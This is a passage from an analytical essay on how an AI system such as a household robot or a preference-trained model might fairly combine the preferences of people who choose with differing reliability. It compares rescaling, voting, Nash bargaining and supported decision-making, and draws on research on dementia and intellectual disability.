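Rescaling cannot supply missing information. In another experiment, Poddar and colleagues flipped some of their simulated users' answers. With a quarter of the answers flipped, their system still predicted choices better than earlier methods, especially when it had more answers from each user. With half of them flipped, the answers contained no information, and the system did no better than the pooled model.

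Suppose the robot faces many decisions between two options. Ana's and Ben's true utility differences each vary across decisions with mean 0 and variance 1, and each person gives five answers about every decision. If each answer is as informative as one near indifference, the error in an estimated utility difference has variance 4/(5β²), which is 0.05 for Ana and 3.2 for Ben.

Ben's estimates therefore have a variance of 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, where 1 comes from his true preferences and 3.2 from error. Their standard deviation is 2.05, about twice that of his true preferences, so when the robot divides by this standard deviation, his true preferences shrink by about half. The table compares this rescaling with posterior means and with plain estimates that use the correct β but no prior. The share passed on is the average increase in a person's contribution to the combined score when their true utility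 difference rises by 1.

| What the robot adds up | Share passed on, Ana | Share passed on, Ben | Typical random error, Ana | Typical random error, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior means | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Estimates divided by their spread | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Plain estimates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.79 |

Dividing by the spread reduces Ana's influence from four times Ben's to twice his. The share passed on is the square root of the share under posterior means, so it approaches 1 sooner as answers accumulate. After 50 answers about each decision, Ben's share is 0.87 instead of 0.76. The robot gets the same result if it rescales the posterior means, because shrinkage divides all of Ben's estimates by the same number and rescaling cancels that division.

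Rescaling thus fully corrects a misread scale but only partly corrects for uncertainty, and it gives Ben's random error more influence on the family's decisions. We can calculate the effect if the two people's preferences are independent and normally distributed. With posterior means, the chosen option is better than the other one by an average of 0.70 for Ana and 0.17 for Ben, a total of 0.87. With rescaling, the gains are 0.55 and 0.28, a total of 0.83. With plain estimates, each gains 0.35, a total of 0.70. (With perfect knowledge, each would gain 0.56.) Compared with posterior means, rescaling therefore raises Ben's gain by more than half and lowers the total by 5 percent, which seems a reasonable tradeoff to anyone who cares how the benefits are shared.

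Without a prior, the Bradley-Terry estimate is also infinite when someone picks the same option all five times, as Ana usually does at a true difference of 1. A working system therefore needs a prior or has to combine answers to related questions.

The exchange is much worse for someone with a β of 0. If the grandparent chooses at random, the estimates of the grandparent's utilities are all error, and dividing by their spread gives that error as much weight as Ana's estimates. Ana would gain 0.78 per decision if the robot served only her. Adding the grandparent's rescaled estimates reduces her gain to 0.55 without helping the grandparent. Posterior means avoid this loss because they stay at 0 for a random chooser. Designers who rescale should therefore first check that a person's estimates contain more than chance variation.

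### People who truly care less

Rescaling also magnifies the preferences of people who have little at stake. If Ben's choices were erratic only because he cared one eighth as much as Ana, rescaling would still give them equal influence. Defenders of the second view would call this a mistake.

The answer depends partly on which decisions the robot uses to set the scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method narrow if it rescales utilities within each decision and broad if it uses one scale for all the decisions that might arise. With only two options, narrow rescaling turns every decision into a majority vote, because each person's utilities become 0 and 1. A weak preference then counts as much as a strong one. The results can also form a cycle, with soup beating pasta, pasta beating fish and fish beating soup. Broad rescaling avoids both problems. If Ben doesn't mind what he eats but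 cares a lot about his bedtime, his preferences about dinner count for much less than his preferences about bedtime.

Broad rescaling cancels β only if β is the same for all of a person's choices. Suppose Ben cares equally about dinner and bedtime, but the long dinner menu confuses him. His β might be 0.5 for dinners and 4 for bedtimes. The robot would conclude that he cares eight times as much about bedtime, and his dinner preferences would count for little in the combined score. Rescaling dinners and bedtimes separately would correct this, but it would also erase any real difference in how much a person cares about the two.

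Some people do care less about everything. Choices alone can't identify them, so designers have to risk one of two mistakes. Suppose the robot has very long records, and Ana's and Ben's preferences are again independent and normally distributed. If they care equally but the robot leaves Ben's utilities at an eighth of Ana's scale, their total gain is 21 percent below the best possible. The loss is the same if Ben cares an eighth as much and the robot rescales his utilities to match Ana's.

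The two mistakes differ in who bears the loss. In the first, Ben gets 0.10 per decision instead of 0.56, a loss of more than 80 percent, while Ana gains. In the second, Ana gets 0.56 instead of 0.79, a loss of 29 percent. Designers who have no evidence either way and want to avoid very large losses for any one person have a reason to rescale.

If someone is completely indifferent, their range and standard deviation are both 0, so the formulas would divide by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such utilities unchanged, since they cannot affect the decision. But anyone with even the slightest preference gets a full share of influence. Utilities estimated from real choices are hardly ever exactly equal, so even a person who doesn't care will usually get a full share.

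### Which options to include

Another drawback, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge, is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose lobster is added to the list of dinners, and Ana likes it so much that her range grows from 4 to 8, while Ben's stays at 4. Her preference for x over y now counts for 1/8, and his for y over x still counts for 1/4, so the robot switches from a tie to y even though nobody has changed their mind about x or y. This happens even if the family can never afford lobster.

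In 1951, Arrow called rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Dhillon and Mertens respond by assuming a list of options broad enough to contain everyone's best and worst possibilities. Lobster would already be on the list, so adding it later would change nothing. But whoever writes the list influences how much everyone counts. A designer who included many foods that a toddler hates and few that adults hate could widen the toddler's range and so reduce the toddler's say over ordinary meals.

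Gonczarowski and Segev propose calculating each person's range only over options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other option, or lottery between options, is better for someone without being worse for someone else. Adding a dinner that everybody dislikes then has no effect. Lobster could still change the result if it is Ana's favourite, because nothing else would be as good for her. The robot must also work out which options are on the frontier, and errors in Ben's estimates could lead it to include the wrong ones.

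*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, states that a normalization that never passes over an option everyone prefers must either have this dependence on irrelevant options or let one person dictate the result. It adds that no such normalization is immune to lying unless there is a dictator. Rescaling does stop people from gaining influence by multiplying all their stated utilities by ten. But Ana could still make her preference for x over y look stronger by pretending that y was her least favourite dinner.

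### Equal range as a value judgement

A more basic criticism is that people's choices don't show that the gap between their best and worst options matters equally to each of them. The dispute goes back to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person and society as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models, cites a version of the theorem as a reason to learn a reward function that adds up users' utilities.

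Amartya Sen and John Weymark denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism. A utility of 0.7 for fish describes which gambles a person would accept, but not necessarily how good fish is for them. Someone who dislikes risk might accept fish in place of a 70 percent chance of their favourite dinner, even though their enjoyment of fish lies only halfway between the worst dinner and the best. Other numbers, such as the square of each gamble's utility, would rank the gambles in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking which numbers measure well-being. The sum of the original utilities may therefore not measure anything that matters morally.

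Weymark and Edi Karni later replied. They accept that choices don't settle the matter and instead make the normative assumption that differences on the 0-to-1 scale are the right measure of gains and losses for social decisions. They then add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's. It requires society to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. This gives everyone the same weight. If the strength is s and the two people's weights are w₁ and w₂, social indifference means w₁s − w₂s = 0, so w₁ = w₂.

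The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on how strength is defined. If we measured strength in just noticeable differences, the same axiom would give Ana the eightfold weight that follows from Edgeworth's principle. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their reasons for choosing the 0-to-1 scale are contentious, and they don't claim to have a compelling argument for making decisions by relative utilitarianism. Their reply shows that the third view is coherent, but not that someone who prefers another scale is mistaken.

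Aziz points to a guarantee that holds without any comparison between people. If each person's worst option is set at 0 and a decision achieves 90 percent of the highest possible rescaled total, then no other option could give everyone at least 11 percent more utility than that decision does, with somebody getting more than that. This remains true however we stretch or compress each person's scale. The guarantee rules out wasteful decisions, but it doesn't settle a conflict between Ana and Ben.

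The equal scale gives a more attractive answer than total utility in Sen's example of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard. Rescaling cancels the wizard's double enjoyment, so each gets an income of 50 instead of 20 and 80. The disabled person still ends up with half the wizard's utility, and Sen might well want to give that person more than an equal share, which equal ranges do not allow. Equal ranges also ignore the possibility that one person has more at stake than others in nearly everything. Someone with dementia who finds most changes in the day frightening may have a wider gap between their best and worst options than anyone else in the household. Rescaling would stop the robot from discounting that person for choosing erratically, but it would also reduce their real stake to the same size as everyone else's.

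## Fourth view: give each person an equal vote or an equal bargaining position

Even after rescaling, the robot has to estimate how large Ana's and Ben's preferences are and weigh them against each other. Defenders of the fourth view would skip this comparison. They argue that choices show which option a person prefers, but not whether the decision matters more to that person than to someone else. They conclude that a rule should use only the direction of each preference and give everyone one vote or an equal position in a negotiation.

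Voting on each decision separately also gives people no reason to exaggerate, because a weak preference and a strong one produce the same vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences under this rule or under a random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and does what that person wants. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options.

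### Errors cancel votes

Giving each person one vote does not by itself remove the discount. If Ana and Ben each answer once and the robot counts each answer as a vote, Ben's mistakes on average cancel most of his correct votes, as they do in the pooled model. He adds an average of 0.24 of a vote to the side he prefers, while Ana adds 0.96.

A random dictatorship has the same flaw. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between Ana and Ben and then follows one answer from that person, it serves x 68.0 percent of the time, which is the average win rate in the pooled model. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled training amounts to a random dictatorship when people answer without error and each person's share of the answers is the same for every question. Under those conditions Ben would get y half the time, but with his actual error rate he gets it 32 percent of the time.

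The simplest repair is to ask the same question several times and count each person's majority answer as one vote:

| Answers from each person | Ben's majority answer is right | Ben's average effect, in votes | Ana's effect divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 72% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 90% | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 71 | 98% | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The robot doesn't need to know anyone's β for this. For any β above 0, the majority answer is right more often than not, and it becomes more reliable with every two further answers. Ana's first answer is as reliable as the majority of 71 answers from Ben, so the robot can save time by asking her once and putting the rest of its questions to him.

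Suppose again that each person is equally likely to prefer x by 1 or y by 1. With 25 answers from each person and a coin toss when they disagree, Ana gains 0.50 per decision and Ben gains 0.40. If the robot added its estimates instead, Ana would gain 1.00 and Ben nothing. After 25 answers, its estimates would be almost certain for both of them but always slightly more certain for Ana, so every conflict would be settled in her favour. Equal votes therefore lower the total by 10 percent and give Ben most of what he would get if he never made mistakes. This is a much better trade-off than after one answer each, when equal votes lowered the total from 0.96 to 0.60.

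Repetition helps less when the options differ little in value. If x and y differ by only 0.1 for each person, Ben's majority answer is right 55 percent of the time after 25 answers, compared with 84 percent for Ana, so her vote has almost seven times the effect of his. He would have to answer more than 2,600 times to reach 90 percent. Repetition also doesn't correct a mistake that he makes every evening, such as confusing the same two dishes. For the grandparent with a β of 0, the majority answer is a coin toss however often the robot asks, and counting it as a vote would halve Ana's gain in a two-person household without helping the grandparent.

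### How much average utility a vote can lose

Equal votes don't reflect how much each person cares, so they can produce bad results even when nobody makes a mistake. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

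Pooled training ranks options by their Borda scores. Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. If a majority prefers soup to pasta, pasta to fish and fish to soup, Nash learning chooses each of them some of the time. When one option wins a majority against every rival, it always chooses that option.

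The bound for Nash learning depends on the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. As the utility difference rises from 0, the win probability first climbs at a rate of β/4, then flattens. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it climbs by 1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2. Weak preferences therefore win more votes per unit of utility than strong ones, by at most

distortion = (β/4) / (1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2)

Nash learning's mix never loses on average to the option with the highest average utility, and Gölz and colleagues show that this is enough to keep its distortion within the bound. The distortion would be at most 2.07 if everyone had Ana's β and at most 1.02 if everyone had Ben's. A population of erratic choosers like Ben could lose only 2 percent of the achievable utility, because how often they err shows how much they care. A population of people like Ana could lose slightly more than half, because they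 hardly ever err about anything important, so their choices reveal less about how much they care.

For pooled training, the proven upper limit on distortion is the square of this number, or 4.3 for people like Ana. At high values of β, the distortion from pooled training is at least about twice that from Nash learning. The gap widens when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never produces. Pooled training fits those comparisons well but misranks the two responses that the model can give. Its distortion then grows exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

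No method can beat that bound if each person answers only once. Suppose everyone has a β of 4, 17 percent of people prefer x by 1, and 83 percent prefer y by 0.1. Each option then wins half of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, but x has an average utility of 0.17 and y has 0.083. With one answer per person, the data contain only the win rate, so no amount of data can distinguish this population from an indifferent one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the problem to the curve's shape, because average win rates would determine average utilities only if the curve were a straight line. They report that, under some further conditions, two answers from each person can be enough to identify which types of voter exist.

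Halpern and colleagues also describe a common practice that makes voting cruder. For each pair of responses, developers take the majority vote of several annotators and train only on the winner. This ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In a household with one Ana and three people like Ben, x wins 52.9 percent of the answers, but this practice would count that narrow lead the same as unanimous support.

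### When people differ in reliability

All these bounds assume one β for everyone. If β varies, the proof still works, but we have to use the steepest slope and the smallest total climb found among everyone's curves. With β values from 0.5 to 4, the bound becomes 1/0.122, or 8.2, which is four times the bound for a population of people like Ana. If some people have a β of 0, there is no bound.

Such losses can occur in simple populations. Suppose 44 percent of people are like Ben and prefer x by 1, while 56 percent are like Ana and prefer y by 0.1. Then y wins 50.1 percent of the comparisons, so Nash learning selects it, even though the average utility of x is 0.44, nearly eight times the 0.056 of y. If everyone had the same β, whether Ana's or Ben's, x would win. The loss occurs because the people who care more also choose more erratically.

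Asking everyone repeatedly and counting each person's majority answer would not help here, because y would then win by 56 votes to 44. Defenders of the fourth view have to accept this result because the view ignores strength of preference. They can reply that any rule that avoids it must compare strength of preference between people, and that such comparisons gave Ana her eightfold influence.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a partial solution for systems that can treat people differently. Their method learns one policy that responds to each user's group memberships and meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group the designers name in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-off group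 was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

They too assume a common β, but their proof deals with one group at a time, so it needs only a common β within each group. If people with dementia formed a named group and were about equally erratic, the bound would hold for them separately, and more consistent groups could not weaken it. But the group would need more data. The guaranteed limit on the loss from too few answers is proportional to 1/β and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so a group of people like Ben needs 64 times as many members as a group of people like Ana for the same guarantee. The method also doesn't help with a shared dinner, where everyone has to get the same thing.

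### Repeated answers and average utility

Some researchers keep average utility as the goal and collect enough votes to recover it, as Aiyer and Shao do with repeated answers from each person. One answer per person reveals only the average win probability. A second also reveals how much that probability varies between people, and each further answer adds one more detail about its distribution. A few answers are not enough, because two populations can match on all the details collected so far and still differ in which option has the higher average utility. The possible difference shrinks exponentially as answers accumulate, so the number of answers needed grows slowly as Δ, the smallest gap that matters, gets smaller.

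The obvious method, which estimates each person's utility difference within the allowed range and averages the results, does much worse. It cuts off estimates that are too high but not those that are too low, so the average is biased, and it can need a number of answers proportional to 1/Δ². One of the better methods converts a person's k wins out of n answers into

estimate = (H(k) − H(n − k)) / β

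where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H(0) is 0. Another stops questioning each person at a random point and scales up the later answers to compensate. In simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, although a few people had to give many more.

These methods favour Ana because they assume one β for everyone, but using the correct β for each person favours Ben at first. After one answer, the formula gives ±0.25 for Ana and ±2 for Ben, so a robot serving only the two of them would always do what Ben said, even though his answer is less reliable. After five answers, the average estimates are 0.54 for Ana and 0.96 for Ben, although their true preferences are equally strong. Ana's estimate takes longer to approach 1 because a few answers can't show how rarely she errs. Ben's random errors would average out in a large population, but in a family they would determine what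 everyone has for dinner.

*The Sign Estimator* needs only one answer per comparison because it assumes that tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. People who like an option more than average then balance those who like it less, so the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average utility. The method therefore trains the reward model to agree with as many individual answers as possible, instead of fitting the win rates.

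The researchers tested the new method on 200 personas, which a language model simulated from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. The method reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and cut disagreement with the population's true average preference from about 12 to 8 percent of comparisons. It also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some violations.

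This method has no separate β for each person. It assumes that the random part of everyone's choices has the same size, so it treats any difference in reliability as a difference in utility. It records Ana's preference as 4 for x and Ben's as 0.5 for y, which average to 1.75 in favour of x. The two values lie equally far on either side of that average, so the symmetry assumption holds. The method still chooses x, even though the options are really tied.

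Unequal reliability does no harm if it is unrelated to what people want. If true utilities are symmetric around the same average both among people with a β of 0.5 and among people with a β of 4, the majority in each group favours the right option, and so does the majority overall. Unequal reliability can do harm when erratic choosers have different tastes from everyone else, for example if people with dementia want a warmer room than the rest of the household.

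The paper's formula still gives consistent choosers more influence, even though the paper also concludes that pooled training discounts confident users and ignores the most confident ones entirely. The formula multiplies the discount by a utility that already includes the person's reliability. As that utility grows, the product levels off instead of falling to zero. If the differences between options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, someone like Ana still has about three times the influence of someone like Ben.

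### Nash bargaining

Another way to avoid comparing people is to treat the decision as a negotiation. Each person has a fallback, meaning what they get if there is no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution, which shares little with Nash learning except the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option that maximizes

(Ana's utility − Ana's fallback) × (Ben's utility − Ben's fallback)

The scale of each person's utilities doesn't affect the choice because the gains are multiplied. If the robot overstates all of Ana's utilities by a factor of eight, every product is eight times larger, and the same option still has the largest. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists this scale invariance as one of four axioms that together determine Nash's rule. The others are that no available option is better for everyone than the chosen one, that people in identical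 positions get identical results, and that removing an option nobody would have chosen changes nothing. Because of the last axiom, adding an unaffordable lobster to the list of dinners can't change the choice between x and y, although it can when the robot divides each person's utilities by their range.

Suppose the fallback gives each person the same utility as their less preferred dinner, and the robot can serve x on a share q of evenings and y on the rest. Ana gains q and Ben gains 1 − q. The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half, so they take turns. If the robot misestimates the gains as 4q and 0.5(1 − q), the product is still largest when q is one half.

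Bargaining also works despite some of the uncertainty about Ben. After five answers, shrinkage reduces the estimates to 0.95 for Ana and 0.24 for Ben, but these factors don't affect the bargaining result either. The two still take turns if the robot has the direction of Ben's preference right, which happens 72 percent of the time. Otherwise the robot infers that both prefer x and serves it every evening. Overall, Ben gets y on about 36 percent of evenings after five answers and 45 percent after 25.

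The protection is weaker when the fallback is bad for everyone. Suppose there is no dinner without an agreement, and the robot knows from its prior that, for each person, this is 3 worse than the average of x and y. With the true utilities, the two would still take turns. With the estimates after five answers, x gives gains of about 3.48 for Ana and 2.88 for Ben, and y gives 2.53 and 3.12. The products are 10.0 and 7.9, and no mixture does better than serving x every evening. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) states scale invariance for a change that multiplies all of a person's utilities by the same number. Shrinkage reduces the difference between Ben's two dinners but not the difference between his average dinner and no dinner, so scale invariance doesn't cancel its effect.

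An equal bargaining position doesn't help a person with a flat posterior, because the robot can't detect what they want. If the robot estimates that the grandparent would gain 3 from any dinner, it multiplies every product by 3, so the grandparent has no effect on the choice and the robot serves what the others want. If it estimates that the grandparent would gain nothing over the fallback, every product is 0 and the rule can't rank the dinners.

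Nash's rule can also disadvantage vulnerable people whose wishes are known. If Ana can cook for herself, and that fallback is worth halfway between her two dinners, the product becomes (q − 0.5)(1 − q), which is largest when she gets x on 75 percent of evenings. A toddler or a person with dementia usually has a worse fallback than the adults who look after them. Designers can avoid this by assigning everyone an equivalent fallback, such as a random choice from the menu, but they then have to decide what counts as equivalent.

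*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a related drawback. Two people divide a pie, and one of them dislikes risk, so their utility is the square root of their share. Nash's rule gives this cautious person only a third of the pie. The alternative Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the highest utility they could have got, and the cautious person receives 38 percent. Rescaling either person's utility doesn't change this result either, because the rule uses fractions of each person's own range.

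### Preferences shown through people's own work

Voting and bargaining depend on accurate information about what people want, and people may misreport it. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that almost any rule for making collective decisions with more than two possible outcomes gives someone a reason to misreport, unless one person controls the result or chance plays a large part. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that learns several people's preferences by watching each of them work for their own benefit, then acts for the whole group.

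Lying is less attractive in this setting because someone who pretends to love fish has to cook and eat it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that people act honestly if they care enough about their own work compared with what the robot does later. In an example with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that make lying worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth when people's own work and the robot's later actions matter equally.

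This could also help erratic choosers like Ben, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake for him, although the paper doesn't model such people. But the grandparent may be unable to cook, and a toddler's own work may reveal little about what the toddler wants for dinner.

Fickinger and colleagues want the robot to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs, which again requires comparing the sizes of different people's payoffs. But in one of their procedures, everyone has the same number of points to give. The robot works with each person in turn and rewards each option only the first time that person picks it. The person's first pick earns one point, the second earns half a point, and the third earns a third of a point. The robot then selects an option with a probability proportional to its points. Each person ranks the options only once, so Ben is never asked the repeated questions that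 would correct his mistakes, and they stay in the count.

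## Fifth view: use evidence other than choices

None of the rules so far has helped the grandparent with a β of 0, because they all start from a record of choices. Defenders of the fifth view conclude that if someone's choices are a poor guide to their wishes, designers should look for better evidence instead of another way to process the same choices.

### What the choice formula leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann-rational model describes nobody very well, including people who choose consistently. The model treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, but psychologists have found many errors that run in one direction, and these don't average out however often the robot asks. For example, people's answers shift with the wording of a question.

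Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems assume instead that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, an idea psychologists call resource rationality. Suppose the grandparent gets up to open the window, forgets why on the way and sits down again. The choice formula treats this as evidence that the grandparent doesn't want the window open. A model that allows for lapses of memory can treat it as an abandoned plan. The approach also gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, which could again disadvantage people who can't deliberate for long.

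Their deeper objection is that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons. The grandparent may want the window open for fresh air and shut for warmth, so asking for one and then the other need not be a mistake or a sign of indifference. Some values may have no common scale, in which case neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. A single utility number can't represent this. A robot given both reasons could open the window and fetch a blanket.

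### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than to match preferences. In their sketch, a good general-purpose assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending that one answer is best. It also respects the values behind a request and the interests of other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already collect much training data this way, by asking annotators which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy.

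In the household, such a standard might require the robot to offer the grandparent a choice at every meal and never to serve a dish that causes distress. These duties don't depend on β, but the robot can't learn from them which dinner the grandparent would enjoy. Someone who struggles to choose between two dinners will find it even harder to negotiate rules for a robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people whom a system could harm most, for example when selecting annotators, but that helps only if those people can express a view.

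In a follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would describe what people care about in enough detail to separate lasting values from impulse, addiction and social pressure. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical. Disability and dementia services have more practical experience with the problem.

### Supported decision-making

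Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people the same legal capacity, or right to make decisions with legal effect, as others. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), interprets this to mean that countries must replace guardianship, in which someone else decides for the person, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. The help can be information in plain language, a trusted supporter the person chooses, or wishes the person recorded in advance. Someone whose gestures only a few people understand has the same right to support as anyone else, and anyone may refuse it.

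The Committee rejects tests of decision-making skill as grounds for removing legal capacity. It objects that authorities apply the tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that people who use them presume they can assess the inner workings of another person's mind. The Committee is concerned with legal decisions such as contracts and medical consent, but a similar complaint applies to a robot that gives people less say because it estimates a low β for them.

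When nobody can establish what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgement about the person's best interests. For the grandparent, this means working out what they would want for dinner from their habits, past statements and present reactions. The standard applies only to adults. For disabled children, the Convention makes best interests a primary consideration and gives the child's views weight according to age and maturity. The toddler seems closer to that case.

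Many countries still use some form of best-interests rule, and the Committee has not softened its position. It originally described substitute decision-making by three features joined with "and". A correction from the United Nations (2018) changed the "and" to "or", which suggests that deciding by someone's supposed objective interests is enough on its own to count as substitute decision-making. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the Committee still recommends that countries abolish guardianship.

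The Committee gives little guidance on what makes an interpretation the best one. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that "best" and "true" mean different things here, although readers sometimes take the best interpretation to be the most accurate one. If Skowron is right, a robot couldn't meet the standard merely by minimizing the error in its estimates.

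### Offering real things in pairs

Answering a spoken question about dinner takes language and memory as well as a preference, so behaviour analysts who work with people with profound intellectual disabilities offer them actual items. In an early version of this method, they presented one item at a time and recorded whether the person approached it, but some people approached nearly everything. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of two approaches for identifying reinforcers*, offered items in pairs instead.

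The procedure used 16 items, including juice, music, a fan, a rocking chair and a hug, and paired each item once with every other, for a total of 120 pairs. The therapist presented two items, and the person chose one by reaching, pointing, turning or just looking towards it within five seconds. The person then got that item for five seconds while the therapist removed the other. If the person approached neither, the therapist let them try both and offered the pair again. The procedure took about an hour. It separated liked from disliked items more clearly than the earlier version, and it better predicted which items people would do something to get.

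This is still a record of choices, and the Bradley-Terry model can describe it, though β may change. If the grandparent's β were 0.5 for spoken questions and 2 for real dishes, a choice between two nearly equal real dishes would contain 16 times as much information as a spoken answer about them. Researchers have also extended the method to options that are hard to present as objects, such as social contact. In *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, one participant picked head rubs 91.7 percent of the time and eye contact 22.2 percent.

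### Engagement and emotion

In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026) tested preference assessments with four people aged 80 to 96. One woman could use any of seven items for ten minutes. In the standard sessions, she never touched the book and mostly talked to the researcher. In the adapted sessions, the researcher first chatted with her for ten minutes, then told her there was paperwork to fill out. She now spent an average of 58 percent of the time with the book, though this varied from 4 to 82 percent between sessions. A robot with data from only the standard sessions would have concluded that she had no interest in books, and no reweighting of those data could have corrected the mistake.

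Another woman picked drawing materials in the standard sessions, but the researchers later found them unused. She asked whether the items were for sale. The researchers then told her that someone had already paid for everything and that she wouldn't offend anyone by disliking it. After that, she picked the drawing materials only once, in last place. Her earlier choices may have been consistently polite. If so, a high estimate of β would have made a model's error about her preferences worse. Bigwood and colleagues report that the changes in wording substantially affected the results for only the woman with the book.

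They also counted smiles, laughs and frowns. All four people showed more signs of happiness in the adapted sessions, but those sessions also included more conversation or reassurance, so we can't tell from the counts which items people enjoyed. To learn dinner preferences this way, the robot would have to compare reactions to each dish under similar conditions.

Researchers have also tried measuring heart rate, breathing and skin conductance in people who can't speak. Ballard and Chapman (2026), in *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility*, reviewed 31 studies of adults with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. They found no agreement on what counts as a good or poor quality of life, and the existing scales were not sensitive enough to detect changes from health treatments. The physical measures are also ambiguous, since heart rate reflects fitness as well as emotion.

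### How well carers know the person

Another source of evidence is someone who knows the person well. *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification* (Fisher, Piazza and colleagues, 1996) compared carers' predictions with the choices of six children and teenagers with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. The carers, five mothers and a grandmother, ranked the 16 standard items by how much they thought the child would like them. The correlation with the child's choices in the paired assessment was only 0.19, which could have been chance. For 16 items the carers had suggested themselves, it was 0.32.

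Yet the carers' suggestions were useful. Five of the children were given two places to sit or stand. One place gave them their favourite item from the standard list, and the other gave them their favourite from the carer's list. They mostly chose the one from the carer's list. These carers were better at suggesting what to offer than at predicting how the child would rank it. The robot could likewise ask the parent which dishes to offer and let the grandparent choose among them.

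Most research on carers' accuracy is about medical treatment near the end of life. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent, in studies of dementia or cognitive impairment that reported it as a percentage. Both extremes came from one study of 14 pairs, in which all the carers who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33 percent of those who had only heard a description. In several studies, carers also did better if the person had discussed their wishes with them, but other studies found no benefit.

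Some results are much worse than the median. For *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2016), Harrison Dening, King and colleagues interviewed 60 people with early dementia and their family carers about treatment in three states of health. The carers' answers matched the person's 39 percent of the time on average, and only 51 percent of the time for the person's current health. For *Me & My Wishes Videos* (2020), Neller, Towsley and Wong compared what care home residents with dementia said on video with what family and staff believed they wanted. On life support, 69.4 percent of family answers and 82.2 percent of staff answers differed from the resident's. Residents often attached conditions, such as accepting a treatment only temporarily, and a carer who had missed the condition could easily give the wrong answer.

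Carers also tend to rate people's quality of life lower than the people themselves do. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024) asked 63 care home residents and their relatives to rate the resident's quality of life on a scale where 1 is the best possible and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Residents gave an average rating of 0.768. Relatives gave an average of 0.666 when stating their own opinion and 0.642 when trying to answer as the resident would. Trying to answer as the resident would improved agreement from 0.507 to 0.557, on a measure where 1 is perfect, but widened the average gap. Judging from the published figures, the gap for individual residents varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so subtracting the average gap would still leave large errors for many residents.

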